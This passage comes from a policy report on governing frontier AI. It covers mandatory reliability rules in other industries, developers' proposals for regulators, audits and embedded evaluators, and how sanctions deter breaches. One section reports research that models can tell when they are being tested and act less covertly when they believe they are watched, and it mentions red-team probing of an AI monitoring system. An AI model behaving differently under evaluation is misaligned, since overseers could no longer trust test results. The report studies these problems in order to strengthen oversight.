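A federal law could also weaken the existing rules by overriding state laws. An executive order already directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's and California's laws prime targets. As of July 2026, Wilson Sonsini reported no federal challenge to either.

### How electricity reliability rules became mandatory

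On 9 November 1965 a power failure cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Members of Congress proposed federal control over the grid's reliability, but the power companies founded their own council in 1968. The council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote operating rules but could not fine utilities that ignored them. Utilities followed the rules voluntarily, under pressure from one another.

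Peer pressure worked better while most utilities were regional monopolies. In the 1990s new federal rules opened the wholesale electricity market to competition, and a utility that spent more on reliability could lose business to one that spent less. After large power failures in the western states in 1996, a federal task force and an industry panel both recommended binding rules, and NERC also wanted a statute. The Senate passed a bill in 2000 but the House did not, and the proposal became part of wider disputes about energy policy.

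On 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. The utility FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too close, and its control-room alarm had failed without the operators noticing. Other lines overloaded, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A task force from the two countries found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no power to punish it. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory and enforceable, with penalties.

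Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The industry body still writes the rules:

1. Industry experts draft a standard within NERC, a group of interested companies and organisations votes on it, and NERC's independent board adopts it.
2. NERC submits the standard to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).
3. FERC approves the standard if it is fair and in the public interest, giving "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. Otherwise it sends the standard back. It can't rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to address a particular problem.
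4. An approved standard binds the owners, operators and users of the main grid to which it applies, including those that opposed it. NERC can impose fines, which FERC may review.

FERC chose NERC for this role in July 2006. NERC submitted 107 standards, and in March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them but ordered improvements to 56 of those. All 83 became enforceable that June. Decades of voluntary work had produced rules that FERC could approve within two years of the statute.

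Industry voters could still reject a standard that FERC had ordered, so in 2010 FERC told NERC to change its procedures. NERC then gave its board a way to proceed without the voters' approval.

### FINRA's legal powers

FINRA's authority goes back to the Maloney Act of 1938, which let brokers form associations under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's predecessor registered the following year. Membership was voluntary, but members could give each other better prices than they gave outsiders, so staying out was expensive. From the 1960s the SEC regulated the remaining outsiders directly. In 1983 Congress required nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. The change came because the SEC wanted to stop running a separate system for a small part of the industry, not because of a disaster.

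FINRA sends its proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Most need the SEC's approval before they take effect. The SEC can also add to, delete from or cancel existing rules, which gives it more control than FERC has over NERC's text. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally can't sell securities to the public. Firms can appeal these penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

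Courts still disagree with FINRA about how far these powers go. In November 2024 an appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. Otherwise, Alpine would probably have gone out of business before any government official examined the decision.

### Would voluntary review become a condition of sale?

Hassabis writes that compulsory review of frontier models "could quickly follow" once the voluntary version is "shown to be effective and robust". He doesn't say who would judge the evidence or who would make the change.

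In both precedents, the change from voluntary to mandatory took years and required Congress to act, and the industry body could only ask for it. Electricity rules became mandatory after a utility broke the voluntary ones and millions of people lost power. The task force and the industry panel had called for a statute about seven years earlier. Joining an association was optional for brokers for 45 years, then became mandatory because the SEC wanted a simpler system.

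The executive branch can sometimes act without Congress, as in the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Washington intervened again that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government can also refuse to buy models that have not passed a safety evaluation, as OpenAI's blueprint recommends. But a general ban on selling unreviewed models in the United States would almost certainly need a statute.

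Hassabis's trigger could also make a law less likely after a disaster. If a developer skipped the voluntary review and its model then caused serious harm, Congress would have the same case for a law as it had in 2003. But if the model had passed the review, critics could argue that the protocol was not "effective and robust", which under the trigger would be a reason to keep it voluntary. It is also hard to prove that the protocol works, since a few years without a catastrophe might mean only that no model was dangerous enough to cause one.

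A voluntary period can still give a future regulator tests to enforce, as NERC's standards did. Congress could keep this benefit and avoid an uncertain trigger by setting a date for the standard to become binding, as the card industry did for its new security requirements. A statute could make the review compulsory after two years unless the supervising agency found the tests unfit, in which case the agency would have to write replacements.

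### Who should be able to stop a release

The three leading developers disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the start, while the body Hassabis proposes would gain that power only if review became compulsory. OpenAI's blueprint would make an evaluation by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

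| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What happens to a company that fails | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | NERC; FERC approves | Fines and orders to comply | Federal Power Act |
| Brokers | FINRA; the SEC approves and can amend | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Securities Exchange Act |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | No ban at first; later, no US deployment | Hassabis |
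| Amodei | Federal agency | The agency blocks or reverses the release | Axios; Khan |
| OpenAI | CAISI, under a federal law | The company decides about release, but must publish the findings and its response | OpenAI |

OpenAI's arrangement relies on publicity and liability. A developer that ignored a bad evaluation would have to explain its decision to customers and perhaps later to a jury. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the evaluation binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. If CAISI could finish only three evaluations in a month with five planned releases, two models could go on sale without a completed review. The blueprint acknowledges this problem by recommending that policymakers build up CAISI before they give it this task.

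Khan also warns that if Congress overrode state laws on frontier safety before CAISI had working tests, developers would be free of their state duties while the new federal duties had no practical effect. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the state laws once the full federal framework is in place. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI was ready.

Amodei's proposal offers the clearest way to deal with a company that refuses to cooperate. Its weakness is that the agency would need expertise that the companies now hold. Aviation shows how a strong regulator can come to depend on the industry. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and it accepts software standards written by RTCA, a private association. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress tightened the FAA's control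 over this delegated work. An FAA for AI would probably use industry standards too, but it could reject them and block a model that met them.

Khan suggests that the government may not need a large private testing industry. With only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team could be faster and more independent. That argument weakens if more models cross the threshold.

### Private standards and democratic control

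When a law gives effect to a private standard, unelected people help decide what the law requires. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the Act's real rule-making. Some of these decisions are political. For example, a committee that sets an acceptable difference between a hiring program's error rates for men and women is deciding how much discrimination the law will allow.

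Supporters reply that the Commission decides which standards to request and accept, and that companies don't have to use them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on the Commission's role to hold that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, which means the Court can interpret it.

People ought to be able to read the law, but standards organisations charge for most of their standards. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, that two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had requested from the European Commission. The ruling gives AI companies and their critics a strong argument for free access to the AI Act's harmonised standards, but it does not give them access to the drafting committees.

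A case about cigarettes raised the question of industry influence more directly. EU law requires manufacturers to measure tar and nicotine by ISO methods. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that these methods understated what people inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover small holes in the filter. In 2022 the Court upheld the requirement, but held that standards the EU had not published in its Official Journal could not bind the general public. They could still bind companies that had access to them through the standards bodies.

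American courts have focused on whether a public agency keeps control of privately written rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for everyone else. Four years later, the Court accepted a revised system in which coal producers proposed prices and a government agency approved or changed them. In 2022, an appeals court rejected a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules on policy grounds. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Google's plan for a frontier AI regulator could face a similar challenge because it mentions only a government veto.

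Public control takes time. Khan notes that agencies that issue binding rules normally have to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons for each change. Hassabis wants to revise the tests perhaps every quarter, which would leave little time for these steps. A law could require consultation and agency approval for the level of safety and the general method of testing, but let technical staff replace individual test questions without repeating the process.

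## Checking compliance: tests, audits and certificates

A developer that breaks a binding standard faces no consequences if nobody finds out, and it holds nearly all the evidence. The value of a check therefore depends on how much of that evidence the checker can see and whether the checker can report violations without harming its own interests.

### Four kinds of check

In a self-declaration, the company states that it complies. Outsiders see the statement but not the tests behind it. The statement has some value because a false one can lead to a lawsuit like the one Aerojet Rocketdyne settled, but a company that has misread its own results will sign in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, on the usual practice: "companies write their own tests and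 they grade themselves".

In a procedural audit, an outsider checks whether the company followed its own stated procedures. The auditor reads policies, test records and minutes, and may interview staff. The audit can reveal skipped tests or unapproved releases, but not whether the procedures were strong enough or the tests well designed. Audits for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are mostly procedural.

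In a substantive audit, an outside auditor checks whether a model or safeguard meets a shared safety standard. The auditor needs access to the model to run new tests or repeat the company's. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review of the research, notes that developers decide who gets this access and in what form. Many rigorous audits require more than sending prompts and reading the answers. Researchers who probe a model on their own risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even with full access, an auditor can miss a danger that no test covers.

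Substantive audits also lack a common standard to apply. NIST plans to draft one on testing and evaluating AI, but expects it to be a general framework that doesn't prescribe methods, because they are changing fast. That is sensible, but an auditor can't fail a model against a standard that contains neither a method nor a pass mark.

Standing access is the most extensive kind of access. Outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and stay or keep coming back. They can see how the company uses its own models before release, which nobody can see through an external connection. They can still miss whatever they don't think to ask about, and they may grow too close to the people they are assessing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool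 of qualified evaluators is small and already overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm or supplement a developer's internal ones, "where appropriate". Its members therefore decide how much outside checking they need.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that outsiders can tell how far an auditor relied on the company's word. It recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers. The next level, for the leading companies, draws on more non-public information and covers the whole organisation. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor be sure that the company had not deceived it about something important. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate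 or certify AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they acknowledge this limit on today's audits.

### Google's audit terms

Under Google's plan for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), developers would start with procedural audits and perhaps move to substantive ones once standards exist. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering risk thresholds and matching safeguards, security for unreleased model weights, plans for critical incidents, and internal oversight. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Independent auditors would check this once a year.

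Google wants auditors to check each company against its own framework because agreed national benchmarks don't exist yet. That is reasonable, and the list of required contents prevents a company from publishing an empty document. But the companies' thresholds differ, so a customer could not tell from a pass which model was safer.

Google doesn't explain why the audits should be annual. Between audits, everyone would depend on the companies' attestations. A developer that releases a materially new model every two months would release six in a year, and customers may have stopped using some of them before the audit. An annual date also lets a company correct lapses just beforehand, as businesses that handle payment cards do.

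The auditors would see "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents". Google gives the example of model cards, which are developers' summaries of their models. It argues that a fixed set makes audits consistent and reduces the risk of leaking valuable secrets. But an auditor who notices something odd in a summary couldn't ask for the test logs, or for the email in which a researcher objected to the result. Brundage and colleagues would instead let auditors change the scope of an audit as problems emerge.

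Companies could also address the findings and provide a plan for corrections before the auditor finalised the report. Google lists this term among the protections that make audits "effective and secure" but gives no separate reason for it. The term is useful because auditors make factual mistakes, and fixing a weakness quickly is better than publishing it. However, if the final report describes only the corrected state, readers can't distinguish a company that complied all year from one that complied only in the last week. Auditors could prevent this by including the dates when they found each problem and when the company fixed it.

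Under Google's proposal, the auditor would submit its report confidentially to the FARO, to prevent misuse of security findings and protect intellectual property. An unrepaired weakness in a safeguard should stay secret for a while, but Google would keep the whole report confidential and doesn't promise the public even a one-line result. Customers and legislators would have to trust the FARO, whose board includes industry representatives.

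Suppose a developer's framework calls for an outside test of a model's hacking ability, and the developer skips it before a release in March. The auditor notices in November, the developer runs the test in December, and the confidential report records that the problem has been corrected. Nobody outside the FARO would learn that the model had been on sale for nine months without the test. If the gap didn't show up in the predefined documents, the auditor wouldn't learn of it either.

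Less restrictive terms could still protect secrets. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the overseer, and publishing a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limits. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

### Rules for auditors and evaluators

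Several new rules apply to the checkers themselves. Kalkar and colleagues list most of those in the table.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Requirements for the bodies that audit and certify | Published in 2025 |
| AEF-1 | Outside evaluators of AI | Minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations | Voluntary; published in 2025 |
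| California's AB 1405 | AI auditors | A state registry | Law; auditors register by 2029 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An annual audit by a competent and financially independent third party | Law; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large frontier developers | Assessments every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 |

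ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. They address the problem that an auditor who knows management systems but not machine learning may accept an implausible risk rating. A national accreditation body can use the standard to decide whether a certifier is competent. But the standard covers only audits of management systems, so it doesn't apply to firms that test models for dangerous abilities.

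AEF-1 is a standard for firms that evaluate AI models. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 on two familiar problems: developers withhold information about their models and demand results within very short deadlines. Shared conditions make it easier for an evaluator to refuse a job on those terms, but the developer can still look for another evaluator that accepts, unless a law or a customer requires the conditions.

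Governments have also begun to advise evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance by the AI institutes of nine countries and the EU. Like AEF-1, it is not binding.

California's registry will show who is auditing AI, but registration does not prove skill. The Illinois law goes further by requiring each large developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance with the relevant section of the law (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). That section requires developers to publish a framework, so much of the audit will probably be procedural. The auditor must be financially independent, but the developer chooses it.

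Someone also has to act when an auditor does poor work. Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Small organisations might refuse the work without such protection, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the protection would also make losing the licence almost the only penalty for a careless evaluator.

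Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke their accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. For example, an overseer could give several evaluators a model with a known hidden flaw and record which ones found it.

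### How far embedded evaluators have got

Outsiders had worked inside frontier developers twice before the promises of September 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that a short visit can be useful.

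The visit to OpenAI showed the limits of such access. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days there investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

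In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Anthropic then announced a partnership on 18 September with the consulting firm Accenture, which is to build an evaluation practice. Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products, and in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large firms. This conflict of interest doesn't mean that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient, but the same kind of conflict is why American law restricts the consulting work that accounting firms may do for companies they audit.

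Within weeks, disagreements arose about publishing the findings. Kalkar and colleagues think these disagreements threaten the evaluators' independence, and they also doubt that evaluators have enough information and time to reach strong conclusions. In November they wrote that independent evaluation still relied on "the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies". They work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, so they would benefit from stronger rights for evaluators, but the developers' control over access is not in dispute.

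The terms of publication matter because an evaluator that has full access but cannot publish its findings helps only the developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. If the developer left a serious problem unresolved, the evaluator would report it to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matured, to a government agency.

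Developers have legitimate worries about hosting evaluators. Evaluators who work on site will see trade secrets by accident, and the company's staff must spend time helping them. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before they move to certain other jobs. Banks and nuclear plants already have inspectors on their premises, but those inspectors come from a public authority and, unlike AI evaluators, don't need an invitation.

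### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how hiring and payment affect auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The control plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. That was well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the required samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

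The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
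- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants audited under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

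Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from finding more honest auditors.

The plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern with the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect depends on a few control plants with extreme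 readings. If the highest 1% of readings are capped, the reduction shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations, though other records suggest that the extreme readings were genuine.

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomize when it started.

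### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors already needed certification, had to renew it every two years and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. False reports were common anyway, because the plants chose and paid the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 or a state registry may therefore not be enough on their own, since they can exclude incompetent auditors but don't change a competent auditor's incentive to please a client.

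A developer would still have some influence over its auditor even if someone else paid the fee. METR is funded by donations, but the companies it assesses have provided access to their models and free use of them, and they can stop cooperating. An AI version of the Gujarat system would therefore need to guarantee auditors access to models as well as payment from a neutral source.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, similar to the central pool, that frontier companies would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. If developers still chose their own evaluators, though, evaluators would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Kalkar and colleagues would have an administrator assign the evaluators and pay them for completed stages of work, whatever they concluded. Part of the fund would pay for second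 opinions.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder in AI. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, all able to do much the same job. AI has only a few qualified evaluators, and a specialist in biological weapons can't easily replace one in cyberattacks. With so few organisations to choose from, a developer would often get an evaluator it already knew.

Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's hacking ability. The law sets a limit for each pollutant, laboratories use the same procedure, and another team can repeat a reading ten days later. Nobody has set a legal limit for hacking ability, and a second evaluator can repeat a test only if the developer keeps the same version of the model with the same tools and settings. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

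Still, AI overseers could copy the surprise repeat checks without waiting for a common limit, because the checks only test whether a second team gets the same result. If each test had a 20% chance of being repeated, an evaluator who invented ten results would have about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every repeat. The developer would have to keep the tested version available, which costs little compared with training it.

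### Changing models and worn-out tests

Even an honest and skilled auditor's findings can quickly go out of date, because developers change their models, the surrounding software and the tools a model can use. A certificate issued in January is weak evidence about a model that gained internet access in February. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

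Some models can also distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from both. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

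A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that awareness of being evaluated made models less likely to act covertly. A good score may therefore show only how a model behaves when it believes it is being watched. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the tests by Irregular, they explained away evidence that their targets were real companies. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid the problem by studying records of a model's behaviour in ordinary work.

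Benchmarks can also stop being useful before every model passes them. Once the questions have leaked into training data, a high score may reflect memorised answers. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a voluntary programme that tests models in a closed environment on data their developers have not seen. The first tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet measure the dangers that frontier standards address.

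A fresh, secret test can still be too small. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that can complete more than 20% of a certain kind of hacking task, and the model completes eight out of 50. The score is 16%, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. A certificate with only the words "below the threshold" leaves out this uncertainty.

### Certifying processes instead of single results

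Because of these problems, Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a particular day. They also want any standards body to state plainly that its early evaluations should be trusted only provisionally.

A certifier could assess a developer's safety process, which lasts longer than any one model. It could check that the developer repeats its tests after every significant change, replaces leaked questions, follows up alarms from its monitoring system, and holds back a release after a bad result. The same certificate could cover models that the company uses only internally. The certifier could also begin now, before experts agree on how much hacking ability is too much.

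Requiring developers to retest after every change may bring back the weaknesses of procedural audits. A developer could comply faithfully using a test that always misses the same danger. Gujarat's auditors filed their reports in the standard format, and the false readings were discovered only because someone went back to the plants and took new samples.

A process certificate should depend partly on results. The certifier could require outside evaluators to repeat a random share of the developer's tests every quarter and to add tests the developer hadn't seen. It could suspend the certificate if the developer couldn't explain the differences in results. It could also publish how many tests were repeated and how many gave a different result. Neither figure would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, and a customer could use both to judge how much to trust the developer's own scores.

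## Setting sanctions and measuring whether they work

When a check uncovers a breach, someone has to make sure the company loses more from the breach than it gained. The penalties now available for AI companies are mostly too small to do that on their own, and studies of other industries suggest that checks without consequences achieve little.

### What a sanction has to outweigh

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if it expects to lose more by breaking it than it gains. For a safety standard, the condition is

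p × F + q × L > G,

where p is the chance that the enforcer detects and punishes the breach, F is the penalty, q is the chance that customers and the public learn of the breach, L is the trade and reputation that the company then loses, and G is the gain. The two chances can be very different. With confidential audit reports like those Google proposes, p could be high while q stayed close to zero.

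Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year at the end of July. The figure is unaudited and extrapolates recent sales to a full year. At that rate, California's maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size, 3% of yearly revenue, equals about 11 days of revenue. If the company has only a 10% chance of being caught, its expected cost is a tenth of each penalty.

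| Chance of detection | Expected cost of a $1 million penalty | Expected cost of a 3% fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million, or 8 minutes of revenue | $1.95 billion, or 11 days |
| 50% | $500,000, or 4 minutes | $975 million, or 5.5 days |
| 10% | $100,000, or 49 seconds | $195 million, or 26 hours |

The EU bases its fines on revenue from the previous financial year, so they are smaller relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine equals less than four days of current revenue.

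Suppose skipping a compulsory outside test lets the company release a model one month early. A month's revenue is about $5.4 billion. If the new model raises that by 10%, and half of the increase is profit, the company gains $271 million, which is more than the expected European fine of $195 million and about 2,700 times the expected Californian penalty. If the model raises revenue by only 5%, the gain is $135 million and the expected European fine would deter the breach. Outsiders can't know which figure is closer, and a head start could be worth far more if customers who switch stay. A prosecutor could treat each skipped test as a separate violation, but 20 violations at $1 million each would total $20 million, less than three hours of revenue.

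Lost trade can cost a company much more than a small penalty. If customers who provide 2% of revenue left for a year, the company would lose $650 million in profit at the same margin. A 10% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $65 million, 650 times that of the $1 million penalty. If customers would in fact leave over a published finding, nearly all the deterrence comes from publicity when fines are this low, and keeping the finding confidential removes that deterrence.

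An enforcer can discourage breaches by increasing either the penalty or the chance of detection. Raising that chance from 10% to 50% increases the expected fine as much as multiplying the fine by five. Better detection costs more, because someone has to pay the inspectors, but a company will fight a very large penalty for years. An enforcer may also hesitate to impose one on a company that many others depend on, as Visa hesitated with Heartland. A developer that expects a ruinous fine also has a reason to hide its mistakes.

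The same arithmetic applies to suspensions. Suppose a developer loses as much from each month of suspension as it gained from each month of its head start. A one-month head start then calls for a ten-month suspension if the chance of detection is 10%, but only a two-month suspension if the chance is 50%. Customers could probably cope with losing a model for two months, so the developer would take the threat more seriously.

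Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that enforcers start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if it fails. An AI body could begin with a private warning and a deadline, then publish its finding, inspect more often, impose a fine and finally suspend the model. This approach suits mistakes such as Irregular's open internet connection, where the company gained nothing and would have learned little more from a large fine than it did from the accident. It suits a skipped test less well, because the developer would have benefited from its head start before the enforcer imposed a fine. The first penalty for such a breach should at least take away the developer's gain.

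### How to judge enforcement

An industry may improve without a standard because technology gets better or the law gets stricter, so the improvement among members that supporters often cite may not be due to the standard. Researchers therefore compare the change among members with the change among similar non-members. If members' pollution fell from 100 to 80 while non-members' fell from 100 to 70, members improved by 20%, less than the 30% improvement among non-members.

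This comparison can still mislead, because companies choose whether to join. A careful company may join because it already meets the standard, in which case the programme gets credit for the company's earlier habits. A careless one may join for protection from critics and make the programme look worse than it is. Researchers have several ways to deal with this:

- They compare each plant with itself before and after its owner joined.
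- They match members with non-members that had similar size, products and records.
- They look for an "instrumental variable", something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the result they measure.

Each method relies on an assumption that someone can dispute, so a finding is more convincing if several methods agree.

Enforcers should also publish their inspections, findings, penalties and expulsions, but these counts are ambiguous without an estimate of how many breaches were missed. No expulsions could mean that everyone complied or that nobody looked. Random inspections can help distinguish the two. Suppose a body with 500 members inspects 50 of them at random and finds breaches at five. This suggests that about 50 members are in breach. If ordinary enforcement had caught five, the chance of detection would be about 10%. This estimate is rough, because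 with 50 inspections the true share of members in breach could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, but it would provide some evidence for p, the chance of detection in the deterrence calculation.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The American chemical industry offers the most thorough test of a standard with weak sanctions. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. In a National Academies chapter on trade-association codes, Jennifer Nash observes that such codes appear in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

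The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects from pollution to emergency planning. Companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste but set their own targets, so a company could meet the requirement by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

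The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but as of 2000 it had never done so, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was one reason for the association's caution.

Some scholars expected the programme to work anyway, because executives would be embarrassed in front of their peers, new professional norms would develop and companies would share good methods. Others expected companies to join for the reputation and do little. The underlying difficulty, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004), is that the whole industry often suffers for one company's failure. That company then has too little reason to be careful, and it can benefit from its competitors' good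 behaviour without contributing.

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that facilities must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly harmless solvent. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

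Companies with dirtier plants than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, and none of King and Lenox's statistical models showed that membership had helped. In the simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared facilities and companies with themselves over time, but this test was weak because it relied only on the few companies that joined late or left early.

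Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old rate. A trade association could easily have presented the industry's overall record as proof of success, because toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

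Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for the kind of company that joins Responsible Care. Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants as one instrumental variable. For instance, if local pressure forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would become cheaper for Dow, but the New Jersey cleanup would not in itself make Dow's Louisiana plant cleaner.

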